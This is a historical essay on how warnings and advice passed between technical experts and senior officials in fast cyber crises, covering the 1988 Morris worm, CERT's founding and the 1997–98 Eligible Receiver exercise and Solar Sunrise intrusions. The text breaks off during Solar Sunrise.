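# How technical experts and senior decision makers communicated during fast cyber crises

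## How advice travels in a fast cyber crisis

A fast cyber crisis is an incident in computer networks that spreads or does its harm within hours, before anyone knows for certain what caused it or how far it has gone. Technical experts can examine the affected systems and judge what is happening, but they usually lack the authority to order disruptive action, such as cutting a military base off from the network. Senior decision makers (ministers, generals, agency heads, chief executives) have that authority but usually need the experts' help to tell whether the situation calls for such action. The same dependence arises in an AI emergency, in which an AI system causes or drives an incident that may do serious harm before normal decision procedures can finish.

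Sound advice can exist and still help almost nobody. At 3:34 in the morning of 3 November 1988 Andy Sudduth, at Harvard, posted an anonymous warning to an Internet mailing list that a virus might be loose, with three steps for stopping it. The program's author, Robert Morris, had telephoned him during the night, according to Sunder (1988), in *Harvard Had First Chance To Stop Damaging 'Virus'*. The message reached MIT more than two days later, judging by the time stamps that the MIT chronology *With Microscope and Tweezers* reproduces, and by then engineers there had taken the program apart on their own. (It was, strictly, a worm: a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help.)

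### The six steps

A warning has to get through six steps before it does any good. Someone notices that something is wrong (detection), and someone works out what it is (interpretation). A report goes up to a person with more authority (escalation), who decides what to do. An instruction comes back down to the operators who run the machines, and the operators report whether it worked. In practice the steps overlap and people repeat them. Separating them is still useful because a warning can fail at any step, and the remedy depends on which one.

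Detection fails when harmful activity looks ordinary. In 1988 the centre that monitored MILNET, a US military network, noticed nothing wrong because hosts dropped off the network all the time and the worm's spread looked like routine traffic. The centre learned of the attack from phone calls. This account comes from the *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which records a meeting held six days after the outbreak by the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency. *Calling Out a Cyber Crisis* (Hujanen, Wolbers and van den Berg, 2026) describes nearly the opposite problem in modern monitoring teams, whose tools produce so many alerts, a good share of them false, that analysts grow numb to them.

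People can misread an attack because they don't recognize it or because they don't believe it is happening. Staff at MIT's Media Lab who spotted the worm on the Wednesday night thought it was a runaway program of their own. They killed the processes, went out for dinner, and realized what it was only afterwards. When a German hacker broke into computer systems in 1986, some operators refused to believe it even after others had told them.

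Organisations hesitate to declare a crisis, Hujanen and colleagues argue, because doing so disrupts ordinary work, takes up senior people's time and amounts to admitting a loss of control. Their caution is partly justified, since a premature alarm can set off expensive measures and damage a reputation. When someone does send a report up, each of the many units it passes through may block it, as Ikani (2025) points out in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of intelligence warnings. Delay alone can make a warning useless, because the people who receive it need time to act. A message can also become harder to understand as people pass it on. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1988, information had passed from one non-technical person to another until the laboratory's own specialists had trouble making sense of it.

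Decision makers may have reasons not to act on a clear warning. According to Ikani, Israeli leaders had such a warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, but feared that mobilising would hurt the economy and might prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Other leaders are busy or distrust the source. One way to avoid this delay is pre-delegated authority, which gives a named person permission before a crisis to act without asking first.

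Even a prompt decision has no effect until operators carry it out. Often that means installing a patch, a change to software that closes a flaw. Several patches circulated in 1988, and the people who received them could not check who had written them or whether they hid malicious code. Partly for this reason, the 1988 meeting asked for a coordination centre, a standing body that collects reports, checks fixes and passes advice to those who need it. The other obstacle is the size of the networks. In October 2008 the National Security Agency found a breach of classified US military networks, and its specialists had a software fix within a day, but installing it on all of the Defense Department's networks took well over a year.

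The report back is the easiest step to forget. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did it well in 1988, when its staff put an early fix on a single machine, reconnected that machine to the network and found that the worm got in again. They then knew not to rely on that fix alone. The Defense Department handled this step poorly with a 2015 security plan. In 2020, government auditors found that nobody could give the status of seven of the plan's 17 tasks, because nobody was responsible for seeing them finished.

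### Why cyber incidents are hard to brief

Cyber staff cannot see an incident directly, as a fire chief can see a fire. They rely on their instruments and a mental picture of the network, and Ask, Kullman and colleagues (2023) note in *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity* that two people may picture the same thing differently. So the first briefing usually has to go ahead before the cause or extent is settled. Staff may not even know whether they are dealing with an attack or an accident. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

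Attribution, the judgement of who or what caused an incident, involves several judgements. Investigators may trace an intrusion to a machine without knowing who was using it, and they may identify that person without knowing which government or group was responsible. A minister who asks who did it may want to know the government or group but be told only which machine was used.

Hujanen and colleagues draw on crisis research to distinguish urgent situations, in which people know the solution but lack time, from crises, in which they lack both time and a clear solution. An expert who presents a crisis to decision makers as merely urgent will promise a fix that does not exist yet.

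The evidence is also scattered. In 1988 Cornell had revealing mail logs, Berkeley had people who knew the flawed software, and other sites each had another piece of the evidence. More than 75 researchers and administrators had to meet to put together a single chronology. Today software vendors, customers and agencies in several countries may each hold part of the evidence, and lawyers advise some of them to say little.

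Containing an incident, or stopping it from spreading, also does damage. Disconnecting a network stops the work that depends on it, and the people who run networks are responsible for keeping them running. The command in charge of the US Army's networks reportedly cooperated only intermittently with the Army's emergency response team, probably because fixing flaws could mean taking services down and annoying users. A decision maker advised to disconnect a network will want to know what harm this would do. The technical expert may not know, because the harm falls on people and operations outside the network.

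The network under attack may also be the one people use to communicate. In 1988, sites that shut off mail to keep the worm out stopped receiving news of the remedy. According to a notice on the Media Lab's machines, mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". Participants at the National Computer Security Center meeting recommended a bank of telephone lines to broadcast network status and patches. This was an early proposal for a backup channel, a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected systems.

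### The two sides and their standing

An expert trying to understand an intrusion wants to know which machines are affected, which flaw was used and what the intruder is likely to do next, while the decision maker wants to know what is at stake, the downsides of each option and how long there is to choose. Fixed briefing formats and agreed words for uncertainty are meant to narrow this gap, which can be wide. Ask and colleagues cite a Swedish study of what local and national officials and other stakeholders wanted in a picture of a cyber threat. None of them listed the adversary's behaviour, which analysts regard as basic.

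Better shared understanding may not be enough to improve decisions, either. In their own experiment, Ask and colleagues put 22 Norwegian cyber cadets into pairs and gave some pairs a three-dimensional view of a network from a NATO exercise, while the others worked with flat diagrams. The pairs with the three-dimensional view understood the situation better and found communication less demanding, but the two groups' decisions did not differ. Eleven pairs is a small sample, and two cadets with similar training are very different from an analyst and a minister, so the result is more a caution than a finding about real crises.

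Rank also complicates the passing of advice. *Virtual Human Role Players for Studying Social Factors in Organizational Decision Making*, an article on training for cyber work, imagines a new employee who knows far more about the technology than her supervisor but has no power to influence decisions. The US armed forces had built a similar gap between expertise and power into their careers. They distinguish warfighting from support to warfighting, and their most senior commanders come up through warfighting. In the 1990s, the people who ran computer networks counted as support. In 1990 the Air Force, which had a tradition of rewarding technical depth, shrank its communications command from more than 54,000 people to fewer than 8,000 by placing staff under the operational units they served. In 1997 an Army task force reported that promotion boards tended to pick officers with a warfighting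 background over those with specialist skills. In response, the Army created a career field for information operations, but it abolished the field in 2006 and moved most of its specialties, including network engineering, into "operations support".

Technical people therefore needed others with more standing to win them a hearing. When the Pentagon set up its first joint task force for network defence in 1998, the plan gave ten of its 19 posts to operations, five to intelligence and four to communications, and the task force relied on another agency for much of its technical knowledge. Its commander, John Campbell, a fighter pilot, recalled that for "any credibility with the war fighters, you had to have operational people". William Gravell, who ran defensive information warfare for the Joint Staff in the mid-1990s, was not a technologist but was good at turning highly technical subjects into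 compelling briefings.

Experts who hunted intruders came to count as warfighters sooner than those who configured and patched machines, although neglected maintenance had let many of the intruders in. In 1999 the Air Force analysed the previous year's intrusions in which someone had gained full control of a machine. Most had happened because people had not followed security policy or advisories the response teams had already issued, and the analysts judged only 13 per cent definitely unpreventable. As late as 2013 an Air Force cyber officer still insisted that applying patches "is not defense; it is maintenance", even though the standing of technical experts was rising overall. US Cyber Command became a full combatant command in 2018.

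All this evidence comes from the history of careers and organisation charts. It makes it likely that commanders discounted technical advice, especially from maintainers, but it does not establish that a particular commander did so on a particular day.

### The cases and their evidence

The cases run from the 1988 worm to two AI incidents of 2026. They were chosen because they moved fast, left a public record, and forced a decision on someone above the technical level. This biases the sample toward failures, because public records are most detailed where somebody investigated a failure, and a successful warning often looks like a false alarm afterwards. The cases can show how advice breaks down and how people tried to repair it, but not how often it breaks down. Tabletop exercises fill some of the gaps. Participants discuss and decide in a simulated crisis as if they held real posts, and observers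 can hear advice that would normally stay private, though everyone in the room knows the crisis isn't real.

Logs and messages from the time deserve the most trust on what people sent and when. Many exist for the early cases. The National Security Archive lists 185 documents on the 1988 worm and three episodes of the late 1990s, including intrusion reports and handwritten FBI interview notes. Sudduth's warning shows why the machine record should come first. *With Microscope and Tweezers* gives its delay as 20 hours and then another six, and the government chronology also gives 26 hours. But the timestamps in the message's header run from 3:34 a.m. on 3 November to 5:59 a.m. on 5 November, or about 50 hours. The same two chronologies place the first public notice of the worm at 2:28 and at 23:28 Eastern time. That three-hour gap matches the time difference between the two American coasts,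 so somebody probably converted a time zone wrongly.

Logs have gaps. One MIT machine that may have passed on the worm had been forwarding its records to a computer that was down. A record that a message was sent does not prove that anyone read it. At about eight on Thursday morning, a Berkeley programmer discovered a second way the worm spread and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over.

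Audits and after-action reviews (official or organised accounts of what happened in a response and what should change) come next. Auditors and reviewers can compare records from many places and question the people involved, but they already know how the crisis ended and may work for a body that took part in it. Testimony ranks a little lower because witnesses, though they speak on the record and face questions, often have a reputation or a budget to protect.

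Later recollection ranks last as evidence, however vivid it is. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, eight months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people were more confident in their memories of hearing the news than the accuracy of those memories justified, and they forgot a good deal within three years. Retelling may make the problem worse. In the experiment behind *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, repetition raised witnesses' confidence only in the memories that were wrong, though the effect was small. A retired official who has described a crisis at conferences for twenty years is in much the same position. Recollection is sometimes the only evidence of private advice, and it deserves more weight when a document from the time agrees with it.

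Claims to have given a warning need particular care. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argue that research on conflict prevention has counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Much of the analysis sent to governments was not presented as a warning, or was hedged so heavily that a busy reader could miss the warning. Where the original text survives, it is better evidence than anyone's account of having sent it.

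### Judging advice by its outcome

A network outage does not by itself show that experts failed to warn or that a minister ignored them. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) summarises research by Meyer that disputes the habit of blaming the people at the top. Ikani's scheme judges a warning separately from the harm that follows. It grades analysis, communication and reception independently, each from complete failure to full success. By this measure, American intelligence succeeded fully with the Biden administration before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because the warning was accurate and timely and the administration accepted it. The invasion still went ahead. The French and German governments also heard American warnings about it but remained unconvinced.

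Ikani's grades stop at the point where decision makers have weighed their options. A cyber crisis has two more steps after that, so a warning that earned the top grade can still be followed by a ruined network if the patch reaches the operators a day late. An outbreak can also die out because the malware's author made mistakes, even when everybody gave bad advice. It is fairer to judge each step by what the person there knew at the time and whether the next person heard it early enough to use it.

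## The Morris worm, 1988

When Robert Morris's worm began to spread on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988, the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, and its main users were researchers. Nobody ran it as a whole. It consisted of more than 500 separate networks, and each site handled its own security, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress. The Pentagon owned two of the largest networks. Its research agency, DARPA, had built ARPANET for researchers, and the Defense Communications Agency ran MILNET for unclassified military traffic. Gateways called mail bridges joined the two.

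### How the worm spread

Sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most Unix machines, had a debugging option that let a message carry commands in place of a recipient's address. Many vendors and administrators had left the option on, so the worm could enter as mail. The worm also entered through finger, a service for looking up users. Finger read each request into a space of 512 bytes without checking the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote part of the machine's working memory, causing the machine to run the worm's instructions.

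The worm's remaining route was to guess passwords. Each machine kept its users' encrypted passwords in a file that any user could read. The worm encrypted likely words (the user's own names, a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's dictionary) and looked for matches. Spafford writes in *The Internet Worm Incident*, a Purdue University technical report, that some sites reported that this broke more than half their passwords. With a broken password, the worm could enter other machines where the same person had an account, and machines configured to trust one another often required no password.

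The worm could infect only VAX and Sun-3 computers running Berkeley's version of Unix or a close relative. It deleted no files, but it overloaded machines with copies of itself. Copies on the same machine were supposed to find each other and shut down the surplus, but one in seven skipped the check. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes a central computer at the University of Utah that became unusable 77 minutes after infection. The worm had several routes into a machine, so an administrator who had heard about only one could close it and wrongly think the machine was safe.

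### From Wednesday night to the following Tuesday

The National Computer Security Center compiled its chronology from what participants reported at the 8 November meeting. The first entry below comes instead from Cornell's mail logs, as *With Microscope and Tweezers* describes them. All times are Eastern Standard Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed 2 Nov, 17:02 | The worm ran at Cornell, either as a last test or as the launch |
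| 21:00 | Stanford and the RAND Corporation detected it |
| 22:00 | Berkeley detected it |
| 23:45 | It entered a machine at the Army Ballistic Research Laboratory, on MILNET |
| Thu 3 Nov, 01:05 | It reached Lawrence Livermore |
| 04:00 | Berkeley finished a patch for sendmail |
| 04:48 | Livermore disconnected from the network |
| 05:00 | Clifford Stoll, of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, alerted the MILNET and ARPANET operations centres |
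| 05:30 | Livermore told Department of Energy headquarters |
| 06:00 | Berkeley published the sendmail patch |
| 06:45 | Stoll telephoned the National Computer Security Center |
| 09:00 | Energy headquarters told Los Alamos |
| 10:00 | Energy headquarters advised its seven ARPANET hosts to leave the network |
| 10:28 | The National Computer Security Center asked Livermore for a copy of the worm |
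| 11:30 | The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail bridges |
| 15:00 | Los Alamos received its first patches |
| Fri 4 Nov, 05:00 | MIT finished translating the worm back into readable code |
| 09:00 | Berkeley did the same |
| 11:00 | The mail bridges returned to service |
| 18:00 | The worm was largely gone |
| Sat 5 Nov, 00:30 | The Army laboratory caught a live copy on a machine set up as a trap |
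| Tue 8 Nov, 09:00 | The post-mortem meeting opened |

The first public warning, written by Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, almost certainly went out at 2:28 on Thursday morning. The chronologies give either that time or 23:28 on Wednesday. The later time fits better because the text that Seeley quotes lists Livermore among the victims, and the worm had not reached Livermore at 23:28.

At Livermore, the news quickly reached people with authority. The laboratory's security force telephoned the responsible officials shortly before midnight, California time. The officials put together a team of six, which kept in touch with Berkeley by phone, and ordered the laboratory off the network about two hours after the first call. They told headquarters in Washington less than an hour later. The news moved more slowly from there. Headquarters took three and a half hours to tell Los Alamos,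 another of its laboratories, and the National Computer Security Center did not ask for a copy of the worm until nearly four hours after Stoll's call. There is no record of what officials in either place were doing in the meantime.

Attribution played no part in the response. At 21:30 on Friday, when most sites were already clean, a *New York Times* reporter told Spafford that he had identified the worm's author. The author, Morris, was the son of the National Computer Security Center's chief scientist.

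### Warnings and patches that missed their readers

Andy Sudduth's anonymous warning from Harvard was stuck for almost two days at a mail gateway that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. The delay mattered because the warning described both the sendmail flaw and the attack through finger, which nobody else had yet worked out.

Several people then had to discover the finger attack for themselves. Edward Wang at Berkeley understood it by about eight on Thursday morning, but his colleague left his email about it unread. Two people at Purdue worked it out at six in the evening, and a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus. An hour later Bill Sommerfeld at MIT recreated the attack and telephoned Berkeley without posting anything. A description from the University of Rochester got through that evening. Berkeley's patch for finger followed at 22:18, but Spafford reports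 that it was garbled in transit, so many sites had no usable copy until Friday.

Even if Sudduth's message had arrived promptly, it might not have saved all those hours. He had sent it from a made-up address and closed by saying he hoped the whole thing was a hoax. After a virus hoax that May, a cautious administrator could reasonably have ignored him.

Meanwhile, people were relying on the sendmail patch alone. Livermore's test had shown by 6:30 that a patched machine could be reinfected. Purdue discovered this at 14:50, when its patched machines were infected, and Spafford posted a warning. According to him, people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known for more than 12 hours and never publicized it. That looks too long, since Berkeley finished the patch only at about 4:00, but Livermore had had its result for more than eight hours.

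The worm also kept people from reading the mail that did arrive. At 7:30 on Thursday, Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he could not open Berkeley's warning. He thought a recurring hardware fault was to blame and asked for a restart. He read the warning at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 administrators and two wider lists. Most of the recipients first learned of the worm from his message, which reached the University of Maryland at nine that night.

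Administrators who had several patches had to choose between them. Even Berkeley's instructions changed during the day. Keith Bostic's first sendmail patch worked against this worm but left a way to turn the debugging option back on by sending an empty command, so he posted a correction at 11:12. Neither message contained proof that it came from him. People who knew each other could settle such doubts by telephone, though not always. When the MIT team called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, they had trouble convincing the man who answered that they were not the attacker. They gave him a number he could look up in the network's directory, but he never called back.

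Los Alamos received reports garbled by nontechnical go-betweens and had no Unix specialist on site to judge which patch would work or whether to trust it. Most of the information that reached the laboratory was wrong, and follow-ups were rare. According to the chronology, its first patches arrived nine hours after Berkeley had published one; according to the laboratory's own account, they arrived even later, on Thursday evening. Livermore, which belonged to the same department, had been talking to Berkeley all night. The comparison is imperfect because Livermore was under attack and had specialists on hand, but it suggests that direct contact with the people doing the analysis was more useful than being on headquarters' list.

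### Cutting the networks apart

Sites that disconnected from the network kept the worm out but also stopped receiving news about it. English hospitals had a similar problem when they lost email in 2017. MIT and Berkeley, which together did most of the analysis, never cut their outside connections. Within MIT, two graduate students at the Laboratory for Computer Science began powering off network equipment at about eight on Thursday. People whose machines did not run Unix, and so could not catch the worm, complained. Just after eleven, one of the two students and another graduate student turned the equipment back on and unplugged only the Unix machines. Doing this required knowing which machines were vulnerable, and few people knew that at midnight.

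The Defense Communications Agency faced the same choice on a much larger scale. Its monitoring centre had seen nothing unusual, and the first calls came in around five, from Stoll and then from the University of Pittsburgh. At 11:30 the agency looped back the ports on both sides of the mail bridges, which stopped all traffic between ARPANET and MILNET. A DARPA staff memorandum attached to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) noted that the worm was already on both networks by then. The worm had infected a machine at the Army Ballistic Research Laboratory before midnight, and from three in the morning that machine was attacking others.

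The proceedings do not identify who requested or approved the closure. The Army laboratory is an obvious candidate because it telephoned the agency about every three hours during the crisis, but the agency's account connects it only with the reopening. MILNET reopened early on Friday at the laboratory's request, at 6:45 according to the laboratory's slides, and full service returned at 11:00. The laboratory may have wanted the links open for its trap machine, which it had connected late on Thursday night and which no worm could reach from ARPANET while the bridges were shut. This is a guess, since the proceedings give no reason for the request.

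### What senior leaders could have decided

There is almost no record of private advice from the first 24 hours. DARPA's memorandum states that the agency kept "appropriate people advised", but doesn't name them or describe what they were told. No published document from those hours shows a technical expert briefing a general, a cabinet secretary or an agency head. The clearest case of experts briefing a senior official was on Friday, when the MIT team prepared James Bruce, the university's vice president for information systems, for a noon press conference. They told him that the worm had not tried to destroy data, that it did not look like an accident, and that they understood it well enough to speak with authority. But he needed this information for the reporters and had no decision to make.

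If a senior Pentagon official had been listening when Stoll reached the operations centres at five on Thursday morning, and had closed the mail bridges at once, the worm would already have been in MILNET for more than five hours. Closing them might still have reduced the damage there, but it would also have cut MILNET sites off from the fastest way of getting the sendmail patch, which Berkeley published an hour later. No one could have ordered every site to disconnect, because the universities did not answer to the Pentagon.

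Ordering phone calls would probably have been a better use of authority. According to DARPA's memorandum, the sendmail repair was simple enough to dictate over the phone. From six o'clock, an official could have had the operations centres call every site they had a number for, read out the repair, and warn that it did not stop every form of the attack. The official could also have named Berkeley as the source to trust, which might have spared Los Alamos a day of guessing. None of this required knowing who had written the worm, and a false alarm would have wasted some staff time.

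Managers also needed to hear what the worm did not do. In at least one institution, Seeley reports, they were frightened enough to wipe every disk that had been online. Researchers at MIT had found by one o'clock on Thursday that the worm had changed no files on an infected machine. But they had checked only one machine, and nobody could rule out hidden damage until the MIT and Berkeley teams had taken the program apart on Friday. An honest adviser on Thursday afternoon would have said that the early signs were good and that wiping disks could wait a day.

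The size of the outbreak, which a leader would have wanted to know, is still in dispute. Stoll counted just over 15 infected ARPANET hosts at 1 a.m. and about 1,000 infected machines at 4 a.m. DARPA's memorandum puts the total above 1,000 by midnight. The usual figure of 6,000, repeated in Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), goes back to a television interview on Thursday evening. Bruce and Jeff Schiller, who managed MIT's network, said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and that perhaps a tenth of MIT's 2,000 were infected. Their colleagues wrote in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the tenth was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to all 60,000 hosts.

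A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. This estimate is better founded than one based on a single campus. GAO found no official count, since no organisation was responsible for making one. The researcher also estimated that the worm cost between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to help anyone weigh the cost of a shutdown.

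### How well the informal network worked

Many of those involved thought the experts had managed very well without leaders. The participants at the November meeting credited the "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government personnel, with analysing and eradicating the worm. The National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* also reports that an informal network of users managed and resolved the incident. The timings support this view. Berkeley published a patch eight hours after noticing the worm, and most sites were clean within two days. Nobody at Berkeley or MIT had to ask permission to publish, and a formal chain of approval would almost certainly have been slower.

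They were also lucky. Berkeley's annual Unix workshop opened that Thursday, so about 40 leading administrators were due in town, and some helped analyze the worm. The worm was mild. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly altered version could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while changing them. If the worm had erased files on arrival, a patch after eight hours would have come too late for perhaps a thousand machines.

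The network's other weakness was that it served only the people already in it. Don Alvarez of MIT told the meeting that most system managers knew no security professionals and had nobody to call. Even at MIT, the Statistics Center spent part of Thursday morning clearing the worm from its machines and watching it come back before somebody thought of ringing Project Athena, the university's main computing project, at about eleven. The experts analysed the worm faster than any government body of the time could have, but they were much worse at getting the results to strangers. An official with a telephone list could have helped them with that.

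### From the post-mortem to CERT

News of the 8 November meeting also spread by word of mouth. Two of the MIT team heard about it indirectly at 2 a.m. that day and caught a 7 a.m. flight. Software vendors were absent, although most sites depended on them for patches. More than a month after the outbreak, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied any.

About half of the meeting's 11 recommendations concerned communication. Participants wanted the coordination centre and the telephone broadcast network, continued ties with the informal experts, a single government contact for the press, a way to check where a patch came from, and one place to collect reports of infection. They also asked for legal protection for anyone who published a faulty patch in good faith. The others dealt with a response team, the role of law enforcement, training for operators, backups, and shared tools for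 analysis. None covered how an expert should brief a senior decision maker, or who had the authority to close a network. The MIT contingent called some of the ideas "motherhood and apple-pie suggestions" and doubted they would work.

An episode the next day showed what could happen when officials appealed to senior leaders without good technical advice. A programmer at Purdue had made available a disassembled copy of the worm, a raw listing of its machine instructions. Staff at the National Computer Security Center telephoned several people there to get it removed, somebody eventually called the university's president, and the file disappeared. The MIT team thought the officials should have worried instead about the fully reconstructed source code, which anyone could have compiled and released again. Any infected site could produce a listing like the one at Purdue. This is one side's account,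 by people who sympathized with Purdue.

William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA proposed a more ambitious plan in their 8 November memorandum to the agency's director. They wanted a National Computer Infection Action Team with three levels. Elite programmers from industry, government and universities would do the technical work, a middle group would support them inside government, and an executive group of admirals and generals would have enough authority "to permit fast response when required". This came closer than anything else written that month to a standing link between experts and commanders. Their condition was that any formal system had to be at least as efficient as the informal one.

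Six days later the Pentagon held its executive review. The Department of Defense team had six officials from the Defense Communications Agency, DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Secretary's staff. They concluded that "the extraordinary efforts of a few talented people" and the nature of this worm had prevented a major catastrophe. They asked for a national centre, staffed around the clock, that could recall key personnel, confirm the source of a patch, communicate in an emergency and reach executive-level decision makers "if necessary". They also wanted clearer rules about who was responsible for securing and operating ARPANET and the military networks.

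The resulting memorandum to Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, has a stamp from his office dated 5 December, more than a month after the outbreak. It asked him to sign letters to other departments. One was to the Secretary of Commerce, because the law gave Commerce's standards institute responsibility for unclassified government computers and the National Security Agency responsibility for classified ones. A week later the deputy secretary, William Taft, sent back comments on the package. They concerned the press release and whether to have someone available to brief reporters.

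By then the main decision had been made at a lower level. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, sat on the executive review. On 14 November, the day the review met, he ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. Carlucci's memorandum, stamped 5 December, already described the Pittsburgh project as the model to follow. Claims Journal dates the public announcement to 6 December, but a surviving copy of the press release from DARPA (1988) is dated 13 December.

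The new body, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), began with a coordination centre of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. In a notice to users, DeHart (1989) promised a single point of contact at any hour and presented CERT as a supplement to the informal experts. The standards institute and the National Computer Security Center each set up a separate computer system to carry messages if Internet mail failed, which gave participants a modest version of the backup channel they had asked for.

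GAO's June 1989 description of CERT no longer included the group of senior officers. The Software Engineering Institute later summed up its assignment as coordinating "communications among experts during security emergencies", which left out the people those experts might need to persuade. CERT could recommend that a site install a patch or disconnect, but it could not order either. Its staff knew they would have to earn the sites' trust before anyone acted on their advice. The Pentagon did not set up a task force to defend its own networks until 1998.

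## Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise, 1997 to 1998

An exercise in June 1997 and real break-ins in February 1998 led the Pentagon to create its first task force for network defence. In the exercise, called Eligible Receiver 97, a small team with ordinary hacking tools got deep into military systems. The break-ins, which investigators code-named Solar Sunrise, hit at least 11 unclassified military systems while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Senior officials wondered whether Iraq was responsible, but investigators traced the break-ins to two 16-year-olds in California and an Israeli teenager who had been coaching them.

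### The exercise

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the Eligible Receiver exercises to test how the armed forces handled a crisis. The 1997 exercise ran from 9 to 13 June, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs. It was the first large one to deal with an attack on computer networks, and the defenders had no notice of it. Their opponents were a red team (a group that plays the enemy) from the National Security Agency (NSA). Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), a study of the declassified papers, describes the team as playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces that wanted to make Washington change its policies towards their countries.

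The team prepared for about six months. John Campbell, the fighter pilot who later commanded the task force, described the team's rules at an Atlantic Council panel, *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012). During this reconnaissance, the team was allowed to break into Defense Department networks, including some classified ones, but not to do any damage. It left a small file as proof wherever it got in. It was supposed to work as an outside enemy would, without the NSA's special knowledge, though Campbell joked about how far anyone could hold NSA staff to that. He also recalled that John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, had given permission. Hamre took that post only in late July 1997, so Campbell was probably crediting him with a predecessor's decision.

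The exercise combined simulated attacks on civilian services with real intrusions into military computers. Planners looked for actual weaknesses in power systems and the 911 emergency telephone service, then simulated failures in eight mainland cities and on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The team's priority military targets were the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, the Defense Logistics Agency and four major commands. It got into many computers, interrupted email, and changed or removed data. The exercise also had a physical side, which stayed secret for two decades. Role players hijacked a real ship at sea, and the script included hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii.

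Keith Abernethy, who chose targets for the red team, said afterwards that it had the defenders on the run by the third day and had used about 30 per cent of what it could have. He was describing his own side's success, but the defenders' findings were also critical. The 1999 briefing lists a national decision-making structure too slow for the attacks, little ability to detect them, and no process for coordinating the Pentagon's defence or for working with allies and companies. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps reported that officials had trouble telling a crime from a directed attack, so they could not decide whether the military or the police should respond. Richard Clarke, the White House official responsible for counterterrorism, gave a speech in October 1998, *America's Fight against Terrorism*, that audiences heard as a warning. He claimed that several days into the exercise very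 few people in the Pentagon knew an attack was going on (Clarke, 1998).

### "Who's in charge?"

Campbell joined the Joint Staff that summer. At some point afterwards, Hamre gathered about 30 people in the defense secretary's conference room and asked who was in charge. Campbell, who ran the office for special technical operations, could not remember whether he had raised his hand or jumped because somebody poked him. James Bryan, a new Army brigadier general there to take notes, thought somebody had kicked Campbell's chair. Campbell left with the job of following up the exercise.

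The date of this meeting is uncertain. Campbell placed it in the aftermath of Eligible Receiver, but Bryan's account suggests a later date. He remembered leaving for Pacific Command in Hawaii about a month after the meeting and serving there for about a year before Admiral Dennis Blair took command, which happened in February 1999. That would put Hamre's question around the start of 1998, possibly during Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive (2023) links the question to both episodes, and Campbell said that a whole series of meetings had come round to it, so there may have been more than one such meeting. The two generals told the story on the same panel, so their agreement about the scene is weaker evidence than two separate accounts would be.

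Pacific Command, which the red team had hit hard, had a more basic problem. When Bryan arrived to run its communications, he "couldn't see the networks". He learned of a fault when a call failed to go through and somebody woke him to complain. The commander, Admiral Prueher, told Bryan he knew nothing about the subject but it seemed important, and asked him to work out what the command needed. The operations staff were not interested, so Bryan set up a small operations centre in his own office, and within a few weeks he knew the state of the networks. Until then, nobody on the staff could have given Prueher a reliable briefing on an attack, however well they explained it.

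### The break-ins

The intruders of February 1998 used a known flaw in Solaris, an operating system common on military machines. Administrators had received a warning and an instruction to patch it in December, but many had not done so, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, an account from later in 1998. The flaw gave an outsider full control of a machine. The intruders then installed a sniffer, a program that records passwords as they cross the network, and left themselves a hidden way back in. They also patched the flaw after getting in, the FBI (1998) told its field offices on 12 February.

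The intruders' main targets were domain name servers, the machines that translate internet names into numerical addresses. A base that lost its server could have lost electronic contact with the outside world. The intruders never reached classified systems, but the military ran its transport, pay, medical records and much of its logistics on unclassified ones. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later told a Senate committee that the unclassified systems held the data needed to manage and deploy forces.

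News of the break-ins reached senior officials quickly. Air Force analysts in San Antonio noticed the pattern in early February, and their emergency team notified the FBI on 3 February. By 10 February, according to the FBI's *Multiple Intrusions into DOD* (1998), the armed services and many civilian agencies were running command centres around the clock, and the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, was being briefed. A week later, demand for briefings had grown so much that the FBI ordered its field teams to report daily (FBI, 1998).

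### From an address to a suspicion

Logs on the attacked machines recorded the address of each computer that connected to them, but that computer could be just one stop on a longer route. Many of the addresses in the February logs belonged to American universities, including Harvard and Utah State, and one belonged to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates.

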